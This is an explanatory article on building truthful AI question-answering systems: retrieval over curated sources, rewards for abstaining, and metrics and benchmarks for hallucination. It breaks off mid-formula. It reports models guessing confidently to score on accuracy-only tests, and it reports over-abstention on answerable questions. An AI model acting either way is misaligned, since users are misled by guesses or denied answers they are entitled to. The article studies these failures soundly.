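# Designing AI question-answering systems for truthfulness: restricted sources, rewards for abstaining, and continuous evaluation

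## What a question-answering system built for truthfulness consists of

A question-answering system takes a question and returns an answer, both in ordinary language. Most such systems are now built around a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a passage and then trained further to respond to requests. The model can write fluently on almost any subject, even when it lacks the facts. It therefore often hallucinates, meaning that it presents as fact a plausible statement that is false or that the cited source does not support. Tax offices, hospitals and other organisations whose answers people act on want fewer hallucinations. They can restrict the documents the system draws from, reward it for declining to answer when it lacks the facts, and keep measuring its answers after launch.

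The option to decline is the oldest part of this design. In work on machine recognition of written characters, Chow (1957) put separate weights on errors, rejections and correct recognitions, and his better-known 1970 paper derived the best rule for rejecting and the general trade-off between errors and rejections. Restricting sources took its present form when Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, joined a language model to a searchable copy of Wikipedia. Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, proposed public standards for the truth of what AI systems assert, and institutions to check systems against them.

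### One question through the system

The survey *Domain-specific Information Retrieval* (Verberne, Piroi and Hanbury, 2026) mentions a university student who has been ill and wants to know how the law lets her extend her maximum study time without losing tax benefits. Suppose she asks her government's chatbot for citizens.

Before a user types anything, the operator has chosen which sources the system may draw on. This restriction is the first of the operator's three means of making the system truthful. A fixed collection of vetted documents is called a curated corpus, and it might include the statute, the tax office's guidance and the student-finance agency's pages. The simplest version is a search index that covers only certain documents, which search engineers call vertical search. Verberne and colleagues give Google's tools for patents and academic papers as examples. A corpus can also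 hold material that the open web lacks, such as intranet pages. Verberne and colleagues caution that a designer has to specify the user and the task as well as the content. A caseworker who needs every relevant ruling and a student who needs one correct sentence may search the same documents but need different systems.

The system then looks for passages that bear on the question and hands them to the model, which writes an answer from them. This is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia, as it stood in December 2018, into 21 million chunks of 100 words. One neural network turned every chunk into a list of numbers, another did the same for the question, and the retriever picked the chunks whose numbers best matched the question's. A second component, the generator, received the question and a retrieved passage joined into one text. In the simpler of their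 two designs, the probability of an answer y to a question x is a weighted sum over the retrieved passages z:

P(y | x) ≈ Σ P(z | x) · P(y | x, z)

The first factor measures how well the passage fits the question, and the second measures how likely the generator is to write that answer given that passage. An operator can also use a simpler system. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) describes one in which an off-the-shelf search program finds text on Wikipedia and the experimenters attach it to the question.

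RAG is attractive to a public body because the operator can change its answers by changing the documents. To show this, Lewis and colleagues listed 82 world leaders whose posts had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. They asked their system who held each post, once with a document index from each date, without retraining the model in between. It correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the matching index, but only 12% and 4% with the wrong one. If the rules on study time change in January, the operator can replace the relevant page, but until someone does, the system will keep giving last year's answer.

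The generator can still answer from what it learned in training. On a standard set of test questions, the 2020 system answered correctly 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer. Its makers counted this as an advantage over programs that can only copy out a span of text. But the generator also produces wrong answers this way, and the student cannot trace either kind to a document. An answer is grounded if the documents supplied to the model support every claim in it. Restricting the corpus limits what the retriever can find, but does not by itself make the answers grounded.

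Suppose next that the retrieved passages cover illness and study time but do not mention tax benefits. The system must now answer or abstain, meaning decline because it cannot determine the answer or because its sources do not contain it. Chow's reject option suits this choice. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) presents it as a rule in which the designer sets a loss for each kind of wrong answer and a fixed loss for rejecting. The system finds the answer with the smallest expected loss, gives it if that loss is below the loss for rejecting, and otherwise declines. If misinforming the student carries a loss of ten units and passing her to a clerk carries a loss of one, the system should answer only when its chance of being wrong is under 10%.

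That chance is hard to know. Chow assumed complete knowledge of the probabilities, but *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that designers of real systems usually lack it. The same paper cites later work in which Chow's rule performed poorly when the estimates were badly off. An overconfident model can pass a threshold on questions it should decline. The second means, rewarding abstention, can change how readily a model declines. The usual tests encourage answering instead. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, argued that grading without a penalty for wrong answers gives models and their developers an incentive to attempt every question.

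If the system does answer, it can check the draft before the student sees it. It splits the draft into separate claims and compares each with the retrieved passages to decide whether they support the claim, refute it, or contain too little information to tell. FEVER, a fact-checking test that Lewis and colleagues used, applies the same three labels to claims checked against Wikipedia. Their system was right 89.5% of the time when it chose between only the first two labels and 72.5% when it chose among all three. The drop overstates the added difficulty because a guess is less likely to be right with three options, but an abstaining system depends on the third label. If a claim fails the check, the system can remove it from the answer or abstain altogether.

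Finally, the system logs the question, the passages it retrieved, the answer or abstention, and the time. Staff or a judge model (a language model that grades another system's answers) can later grade a sample. The third means, continuous measurement, uses this log. Keeping the passages matters as much as keeping the answers, because without them a grader who finds an error cannot tell whether the corpus lacked the right document, the retriever missed it, or the model failed to use it.

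### Truthful, honest and faithful

If the student-finance page gives an outdated application deadline, a model that copies the deadline and cites the page will pass the claim check, because its answer is faithful to the source even though it is false. A model that ignored the page and gave the new deadline from memory would be correct but unfaithful to the source. Lewis and colleagues acknowledged that their own source could be wrong, writing that Wikipedia, or any other source, "will probably never be entirely factual". Researchers disagree about which failure to count as a hallucination. According to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), some measure incorrectness against a source, some against facts in the world and some against an instruction, so the same answer can be a hallucination in one study and a success in another.

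Honesty is a third property. Evans and colleagues call a system truthful if its statements match the world, and honest if they match its own beliefs. A system that believed the old deadline was still current, and said so, would be honest but wrong. They preferred truthfulness as a standard because evaluators can apply it without working out what it means for an AI system to believe something. They also saw a loophole in honesty, since a developer who benefits from a falsehood might end up with a system that believes it and so passes every honesty test.

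*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* uses a behavioural stand-in for belief. It treats a piece of knowledge as accessible to a model if some tested condition, such as a rewording with the same meaning, brings out the correct response. It calls an error that disappears under rewording a semantic illusion, and one that persists a confabulation. If the chatbot gets the rule right when the student writes "illness" and wrong when she writes "sick leave", the knowledge was accessible. An operator who tests only one phrasing of each question cannot tell the two kinds of error apart.

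Since no system can be perfectly truthful, Evans and colleagues proposed that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI system of the day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. The standard therefore rises as systems improve. The outdated deadline might be excusable in a system that has no way to notice the page's age, but negligent once comparable systems routinely check dates. To apply the standard, they suggested certification bodies to examine systems before deployment and adjudication bodies to rule on statements challenged afterwards. Evaluators could also search a system's early live conversations for falsehoods. Their main worry was that a political interest could take control of the evaluators and use them for censorship and propaganda. A public service faces the same problem on a smaller scale when deciding who should judge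 its sources, which is one of the organisational questions.

The reasons for declining to answer also need to be distinguished. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, uses "abstention" for any refusal by a language model to provide an answer, whether the reason lies in the query, the model or human values. Refusals based on human values include safety refusals, in which a system declines because it judges the request harmful. If the student asks how to forge a medical certificate, the chatbot should decline even if it knows how, so its refusal doesn't show whether it recognises the limits of its knowledge. An operator who counts safety refusals together with refusals for lack of knowledge will see "abstentions" rise whenever people send more harmful requests.

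### The measures

Take an invented month in which graders look at 100 questions to the service. It answered 60 correctly, answered 15 wrongly and declined 25.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right answers / all questions | 60 / 100 = 60% |
| Coverage | answers given / all questions | 75 / 100 = 75% |
| Error rate among answers | wrong answers / answers given | 15 / 75 = 20% |
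| "Hallucination rate" on some leaderboards | wrong answers / questions not answered correctly | 15 / 40 = 37.5% |

A citizen who has just received an answer needs the third figure, which gives the odds that the answer is wrong. A manager staffing the telephone line for unanswered questions needs the second. Improving one measure does not necessarily improve the others. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested models of the GPT-4o and o1 generation on unanswerable questions and found that extra training in reasoning raised accuracy but made abstention worse.

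The last row causes the most confusion. The best-known ranking that uses it comes from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 difficult questions that models must answer from memory, without documents or tools. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully correct, including partial answers and abstentions. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of medical assistants, also includes abstentions in the denominator. *KGHaluBench* (2026) excludes them from one of its two hallucination rates, which makes that one an error rate among answers. The invented service therefore has a hallucination rate of 37.5% or 20%, depending on which definition its operator uses.

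With real models the gap can be far wider. In November 2025 Jackson and colleagues reported 39% accuracy and an 81% hallucination rate for GPT-5 at its high setting, against 16% and 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Per 100 questions, GPT-5 gave about 49 wrong answers and Haiku about 22, but Haiku also gave far fewer right ones. Leaving partly correct answers aside, roughly 56% of GPT-5's answers and 58% of Haiku's were wrong. An answer from either model was therefore about equally likely to be wrong, although GPT-5's hallucination rate was about three times Haiku's. The news site The Decoder rightly said that a high rate indicates overconfidence, not ignorance, because the rate describes what a model does when it cannot get a question right.

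Those scores are now out of date. On 1 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which keeps the same definition, showed Gemini 4 Argon with the lowest hallucination rate (4%) and Claude Fable 5.1 with the highest accuracy (68%). An operator choosing a model from that page would first have to decide whether a low hallucination rate or high accuracy matters more. The test supplies no documents, so neither figure predicts how a model will behave when given a curated corpus.

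The table doesn't show whether the 25 abstentions were justified. To determine that, graders must also establish which questions the service could have answered correctly. Suppose 80 of the 100 questions were answerable, and the service declined 10 of those and 15 of the 20 unanswerable ones. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the abstention rate as the share of questions requiring abstention on which the model abstains, which here is 15 of 20, or 75%. It defines the over-abstention rate as the share of answerable questions that the model declines, which here is 10 of 80, or 12.5%. Caution can lead to over-abstention, as when the chatbot sends the student to a clerk for a rule that the guidance plainly states.

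Even the count of 25 depends on how abstention is defined. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) instructs its judge model to count "I don't know", expressions of high uncertainty, and replies that point out a fault in the question as abstentions. Jackson and colleagues record a question as not attempted only when the model gives no answer at all. *MedMemoryBench* identifies abstentions by searching for key phrases. "Probably two semesters, but I am not sure" could be an abstention under the first definition and a wrong answer under the second.

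Some evaluators combine right answers, errors and abstentions into one score. The main index of *AA-Omniscience* adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for an abstention, so the invented service would score 45 out of 100. Evans and colleagues noted that a system that never speaks is trivially truthful. On this index, a model that declined all 6,000 questions would have scored zero, enough to rank fourth in November 2025 among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested.

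## Theory: when guessing pays and when abstaining pays

Unlike AA-Omniscience, most tests of language models don't penalize wrong answers, so a guess can raise a model's score but cannot lower it. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that this scoring is one of two reasons why models hallucinate. The other is pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word and becomes inclined to make up facts it does not know. Developers then try to train that inclination away, but they choose between versions of a model partly by using tests that reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

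They open with an example from November 2025, when they asked three chatbots what the abbreviation PGGB stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none said it did not know.

### Why true text still produces false statements

Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model should produce falsehoods even if every training document is true. The proof compares writing with the easier task of telling valid statements from invalid ones.

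Suppose someone mixes a pile of statements, half of them from the true training text and half picked at random from all the plausible falsehoods, and asks for each one whether it is valid. A language model can do this sorting without further training, because it assigns a probability to every text. It labels a statement valid if the probability exceeds 1/F, where F is the number of plausible falsehoods, and invalid otherwise. The theorem then says:

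err ≥ 2 × mis − V/F − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, mis is the share of the pile that the model mislabels, and V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures calibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model puts on statements above the cut-off and those statements' share of the training text.

The factor of two arises because each falsehood makes up 1/(2F) of the pile, but a falsehood is mislabeled as valid only if the model gives it a probability above 1/F. The model therefore writes each mislabeled falsehood more than twice as often as it appears in the pile. The model can also mislabel true statements as invalid by giving them very little probability. A calibrated model must still give statements below the cut-off as much total probability as the training text does, so whatever probability the true statements there don't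 receive goes to falsehoods.

A model therefore makes few errors that are easy to recognise. Pretrained models seldom misspell words, for example, because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays follow no pattern, so information about other people in the text doesn't help a model pick a person's one right date from the 364 wrong ones.

For arbitrary facts like these, the bound can in principle be calculated by counting. A model can only know the facts that its training text contained, so the bound depends on how often someone will ask about a fact that was not there. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates this from the facts seen exactly once. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings were of species she saw only once, the chance that her next sighting will be a new species is about 20%. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* applies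 the same estimate to facts. Because the training text gives no information about an unseen fact, the true answer can be treated as if it were chosen at random after training. The model's labels on such facts are then wrong half the time on average, and the bound doubles this labeling error, so the minimum error rate is about equal to the share of questions about unseen facts. So if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

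The "about" hides some corrections. In full, with s for the share of facts seen once and N for the number of training examples, the theorem states that with 99% probability

err ≥ s − 2/F − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where F is now the number of wrong answers to each question. For birthdays the second term is about half a percentage point. The third depends heavily on N. With 100 million examples it takes off 1.5 points, which leaves a bound of 18%, but with one million it takes off nearly 12 and leaves less than 8%. Strictly, s also divides the facts seen once by the number of training examples, and not by the number of different facts. The bound is close to the best possible, because the supplement also constructs a learner whose error rate is almost exactly s. That learner memorises every fact it has seen, abstains as often as the training text does, and otherwise picks an answer at random.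 Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely corroborate the relationship.

Calibration is the most important assumption. A model that always answers "I don't know" never errs, which the theorem allows because the model is badly calibrated. It assigns no probability to the many answers in the training text. Pretraining pushes towards calibration, because whenever δ is not zero, scaling the probabilities above the cut-off up or down would improve the model's predictions. Later training has different objectives and can undo this. The bound therefore describes pretrained models, but operators almost always deploy models that have been trained further.

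The theorem also makes the artificial assumptions that each fact is independent of every other, that there is only one way to write it, and that the questions resemble the training examples. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the last two fail. Frequent repetition doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Book and article titles recur in many places, so few should appear only once in the training data, yet models are notorious for inventing references. The proposed explanation is that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the *Nature* paper, gives a clearer example of a model unsuited to its task. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK, whereas DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out first, correctly counted one.

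Whether hallucination is inevitable depends on what counts as a hallucination. According to the preprint, it is inevitable only for pretrained models, since anyone can build a system that answers a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, claim to prove that no model can avoid it. They list all possible models and all possible inputs, then define a "truth" that differs from the first model's output on the first input, from the second model's output on the second input, and so on, which makes every model wrong somewhere. Their less contrived example is the halting problem. No program can determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop, so a model that answers yes or no each time must be wrong infinitely often.

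Both proofs count anything other than the true answer as a hallucination, and the halting proof allows only yes or no as a reply. If a model may abstain, the proofs show only that it cannot answer every question correctly. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the preprint for general readers, also states that accuracy will never reach 100%, but that models can avoid hallucination by abstaining. This is logically correct, but the calculator and its list of questions avoid errors by answering very little. An operator also wants coverage, and must decide how many errors to accept to get it.

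### The answering rule

Ordinary accuracy gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns zero. Even guessing someone's birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from prominent leaderboards in mid-2025 and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a judge model rates replies from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, an abstention could score 3 or 4, below the 5 or 6 given to a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

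Now let a wrong answer cost L points. A model that answers with a chance p of being right earns, on average,

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L = p − (1 − p)L

Answering beats abstaining when this exceeds zero, that is, when p > (1 − p)L. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + L) > L, and so

p > L/(1 + L) = t

which is the correctness threshold. With L = 3 the threshold is 75%. A model that is 60% sure would earn 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 by answering, so it should abstain even though it is more likely to be right than wrong.

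| Error penalty L | Threshold t | Average score for answering when p = 0.6 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | answer |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | abstain |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | abstain |

This scoring rule is Chow's reject option with losses converted to points. The student-finance chatbot, with its loss of ten for misinforming the student and one for passing her to a clerk, belongs in the last row. Adding one point to every outcome gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for referring her to the clerk and -9 for a wrong answer. An examiner can also give zero for errors and t points for abstaining, which leads to the same decisions. (The preprint gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3.) Exams for humans have long used such rules, including India's JEE, NEET and GATE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

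A very small penalty can change which model looks better. SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and OpenAI published these results for two of its own models:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

The older model, o4-mini, is more accurate by two percentage points. If each wrong answer carries a penalty of L, the newer model scores 0.22 − 0.26L per question and o4-mini scores 0.24 − 0.75L. The scores are equal when 0.49L = 0.02, at L ≈ 0.04, so the newer model is preferable if a wrong answer does at least a twentieth as much harm as a right answer does good. At L = 1, the newer model scores −0.04 and o4-mini scores −0.51, so both would have done better by declining every question, which scores 0.

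Kalai and colleagues repeated the comparison and got somewhat different figures. GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0% of the questions and wrong on 20.8%, while o4-mini was right on 20.6% and wrong on 76.8%. With these figures the ranking reverses at about 0.08, so the crossing point varies between runs but is very small in both. The researchers then told both models that only right answers would earn credit and that they should guess when unsure. GPT-5-mini almost stopped declining to answer, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%. The older model, o4-mini, had led because it guessed more readily. GPT-5-mini's caution had also lost it few right answers. Under the new instruction, it attempted about 62 more questions in every 100 and gave about 6 more right answers and 56 more wrong ones.

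### Telling the model what an error costs

That instruction is the simplest case of an open rubric, a test question that states how errors and abstentions are scored. Kalai and colleagues propose adding a sentence to each question that gives the threshold and the points for right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know". Without a stated rule, no single imperfect model can be best under every penalty, because larger penalties for errors favour models that abstain more often. A model given the rule can adjust how often it abstains, as students do in an exam with negative marking.

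Kalai and colleagues asked which kinds of scoring would favour adopting a simple method for reducing hallucination. The model answers a question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the system gives the first answer; otherwise, it abstains. In February 2026 they tried this method on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using GPT-4.1 to grade the answers.

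Without a stated rule, the check lowered the accuracy of all four models. The share of wrong answers, which follows from subtracting each model's score at L = 1 from its accuracy, fell much further:

| Model | Right, alone → with check | Wrong, alone → with check | Penalty above which the check pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | about 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | about 0.2 |
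| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | about 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | about 0.3 |

A developer who ranks by accuracy would reject the check for all of these models. A developer who gives one point for a right answer and subtracts half a point for an error would adopt it for three of them and be close to indifferent about Gemini. The check leaves some errors, since a model can make the same mistake twice, and it takes three calls to the model instead of one.

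When the question stated the scoring, the check raised every score. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 0.71 to 0.73 at L = 0 and from 0.46 to 0.55 at L = 1. GPT-5 rose from 0.50 to 0.51 at L = 0 and from 0.18 to 0.30 at L = 1. Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics consistently encourage developers to adopt the check, whereas ordinary accuracy scoring discourages it.

At L = 0, abstaining is pointless, so the experimenters had the model choose the better of its two responses instead. That gained one or two points per model, but it improved the guesses and didn't test abstaining, so the result is weaker support than it looks. At L = 1, the check would have improved scores even without a statement of the rule. When the graders applied the penalty silently, Gemini's score still rose from 0.43 to 0.52. The penalty makes the check worth adopting, whether or not the prompt states it.

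Stating the penalty in the question raised the models' scores even without the check. At L = 1, GPT-5 rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4 from 0.02 to 0.22. At L = 0, Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 0.37 to 0.46, which suggests that its ordinary accuracy partly reflects a reluctance to guess.

At the penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check. A model that accurately estimated its chances of being right would never average less than zero, because it could always abstain and score zero. In all but one case, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. A public service with L = 9 would have done better with a system that passed every SimpleQA question to a clerk.

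### How far the argument reaches

The answering rule is simple arithmetic, but there are doubts about how well it works in practice. As Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, users hardly ever say how sure they want a system to be. An open-rubric test therefore measures how a model responds to instructions it rarely receives in use. An operator can partly fix this by stating a threshold in the system message, the standing instructions that accompany every question. But one threshold will not suit every question. Inventing a meaning for an acronym does less harm than inventing a load limit for a lift, and overestimating that limit is worse than underestimating it. A test with hidden penalties set for each question could check whether a model judges such stakes for itself, though someone would first have to put numbers on the harms.

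The rule also applies only if every reply is right, wrong or an abstention. A hedged reply does not fit these categories, and neither does a long answer with four true statements and one false deadline. The instructions for AA-Omniscience give an example in which a model replies that it does not know who proposed a thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, and Jackson and colleagues have their judge model record the question as not attempted. A user would have learned something from that reply, but it gets the same score as an abstention.

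The rule treats p as known, as Chow's did. The negative scores at high penalties show how badly the models of early 2026 estimated it. Training with the same points as rewards may improve the estimate, as may using other signals of confidence, but this needs to be tested experimentally.

The claim about causes has the weakest support. The SimpleQA experiment shows that a different scoring rule would make a different version of a system win, but not that developers would then release that version, or that today's models guess because accuracy dominates leaderboards. OpenAI's own releases count somewhat against a strong form of the claim, since gpt-5-thinking-mini came out after o4-mini with lower accuracy on SimpleQA and a third of the errors. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, and they place much of the responsibility on public benchmarks and less on the companies that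 train models to do well on them. Their ties to OpenAI don't affect the proofs, which anyone can check, but are a reason to want independent evidence that scoring drives behaviour.

### Whether scoring has changed

OpenAI argued in 2025 that adding a few hallucination tests would achieve little and that the scoring of the main benchmarks had to change. Since then, some developers and evaluators have begun to penalize models for errors.

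Anthropic reports a "net score", the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is the rule with L = 1 and a threshold of 50%. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 as an example. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the later system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic calculated the score on three sets of questions that the model answered without tools such as web search. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, although it would have looked better on accuracy alone.

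AA-Omniscience uses the same penalty, with a partly open rubric. Its prompt tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not by how much, so the model cannot work out that the confidence threshold for answering is 50%. Jackson and colleagues considered the penalty harsh because a model that answered nothing would rank high, and suggested that a later version might halve it, which would lower the threshold to a third. In November 2025, the most cautious of the 36 models tested still attempted 42% of the questions.

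AA-Omniscience has also become part of a main scoreboard. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis added it when revising its Intelligence Index, the overall ranking for which the company is best known. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now lists it as one of nine tests in version 5.0.1. This is close to what Kalai and his co-authors asked for, though on a modest scale. Another of the nine derives from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark that they found gives no credit for abstaining.

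Scores on AA-Omniscience have risen quickly. In November 2025 only three models scored above zero, led by Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8. Gemini 3 Pro reached 13 soon afterwards, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. In April 2026 GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, but bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 86% for it, against 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. Counting errors as well, Artificial Analysis placed GPT-5.5 third with 20, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 33 and Claude Opus 4.7 with 26. After Artificial Analysis added GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, that model led with 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43.

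In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy and issued version 1.1, so older and newer scores are not comparable. On 1 November Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, Claude Opus 5.5 second with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 third with 46. Developers could train on the questions that the company publishes, but there is little sign that they have, because scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models.

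The published figures also make it possible to work out how many wrong answers lie behind each score:

| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1 | 54% | 41% | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57% | 37% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67% | 24% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | about 59% | about 5% | 54 |

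Most of the rise on version 1 came from knowledge. Claude Fable 5.1 gave nearly twice as many right answers as Claude 4.1 Opus and about a quarter fewer wrong ones. But when it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining about 73% of the time, against 49% for the older model. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the questions a stronger model fails are harder, but they provide no evidence that a year of penalised scoring had made Anthropic's models more likely to abstain. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11% and leads with fewer right answers than Fable. A low hallucination rate is not enough by itself, though. Gemini 4 Argon's is only 4%, but it is not among the top three, so it can have answered no more than about 48% of the questions correctly.

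The ranking still depends on Artificial Analysis' choice of penalty, L = 1. By the figures in the table, Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher than Gemini 4 Carbon for any penalty below about 0.5. A penalty that low might suit someone who looks up every answer anyway. At the student-finance service's penalty of 9, Carbon would earn about 0.17 points per question and Fable would lose 1.3.

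## Experiments on teaching models to abstain

The answering rule depends on the probability that an answer is right, which nobody can measure directly in a model. Researchers have tried to estimate it from signals that an existing model produces when it answers, and have also used rewards to train models to abstain without outside help. The training experiments used open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). These models are much less capable than the leaders on AA-Omniscience, so the comparisons within each experiment matter more than the exact figures.

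### Signals of confidence

A simple way to decide when a model should abstain is to ask it the same question more than once and check whether its answers agree, as in the two-response check that Kalai and colleagues tried. This assumes that a model's answers vary more when it makes them up than when it has learned them. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) measured how similar a model's responses to the same question were and had the model abstain when too few matched. Another method, semantic entropy, groups the responses by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups.

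Agreement misses errors that a model repeats, and it may also reveal little about whether a question has an answer. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that when semantic entropy was used to rank one answerable and one unanswerable question, the ranking was correct about 53% of the time, averaged over ten models, compared with 50% by chance.

An operator can also ask the model how sure it is. In the P(True) method, the model sees the question with its own proposed answer and judges whether the answer is correct. The system then compares the probabilities the model gives to "True" and "False". Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tried this on Qwen3-14B with 2,000 trivia questions. The system released an answer only if the resulting probability that it was correct exceeded 65% in one test and 85% in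 another. If the probabilities had been accurate, fewer than 35% of the released answers would have been wrong in the first test and fewer than 15% in the second. Across both tests, the system answered 71% of the questions and got 36% of those answers wrong.

In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) had models list the pieces of information that a question requires, rate their confidence in each from 0 to 1, and answer only if the average reached a threshold. Şenol tested eleven models, from Llama 3 8B to GPT-5.5, on the 817 multiple-choice questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. At a threshold of 0.9, the models answered 88% of the questions, and wrong answers fell from 13.1% to 8.9% of all questions.

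Self-questioning also withheld many right answers. Of every 100 abstentions, 69 were on questions the same model got right when it simply reasoned and answered. Abstaining at random would have withheld about 87 right answers. Still, the method raises the score only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about two points. It did better on 300 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, where it cut five models' wrong answers from 41% to 27% of all questions. There it would raise the score at any penalty above about a quarter of a point.

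However, the models' ratings could not be read as probabilities, since only 67% of the answers to the search queries that passed the 0.9 threshold were right. Self-questioning also takes three calls to the model instead of one. The TruthfulQA results need some caution, because eight of the eleven models scored between 89.0% and 89.2% when they answered directly, including the small Mistral 7B and GPT-5.5. Models that differ so much in ability should not score so alike unless something in the test, such as errors in its answer key, sets a ceiling.

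Researchers can also train a classifier, a small program that sorts inputs into categories, on the numbers that pass between a model's layers as it reads a question. The classifier may pick up signs of uncertainty that don't appear in the model's reply. But researchers need access to those numbers, which companies that sell models as an online service generally don't provide.

### Setting a threshold

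An operator needs a set of questions with graded answers to turn any of these signals into a decision. Terven and colleagues used 500 such questions. They recorded each answer's P(True) score and whether the answer was right, then fitted a curve that converts scores into probabilities. If only 60% of answers with a score near 0.95 were right, a new answer with that score would get a 60% probability of being right. The system answers when this probability exceeds the threshold set by the error penalty. This correction reduced the error rate among answers from 36% to 23%, but coverage fell from 71% to 20%.

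The correction changes where the system stops answering but keeps the answers in the same order of confidence. A risk-coverage curve shows how good that order is. To draw one, the operator sorts the graded answers from most to least confident, then calculates the coverage and the error rate among the answers given at each threshold. The error rate falls steeply as coverage shrinks if the confidence signal is good, but stays roughly flat if the signal is useless, because the errors are then spread evenly through the list.

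Terven and colleagues obtained a better curve by training a selector, a copy of the model with a small add-on that learned from 8,000 graded answers to predict whether an answer was right. The model that wrote the answers stayed unchanged.

| Signal | Threshold | Coverage | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected P(True) | 65% | 40% | 23% |
| Trained selector | 65% | 41% | 16% |
| Corrected P(True) | 85% | 0.1% | 0% (two answers) |
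| Trained selector | 85% | 21% | 11% |

At the lower threshold, both systems answered about two-fifths of the questions, but the selector let through fewer wrong answers. At the higher threshold, P(True) let through almost no answers.

These figures describe the questions in the test. Conformal methods add a guarantee about the next question. The operator chooses a tolerable rate of wrong answers, α, and in the simplest version takes the lowest threshold at which n graded questions satisfy

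(wrong answers given + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

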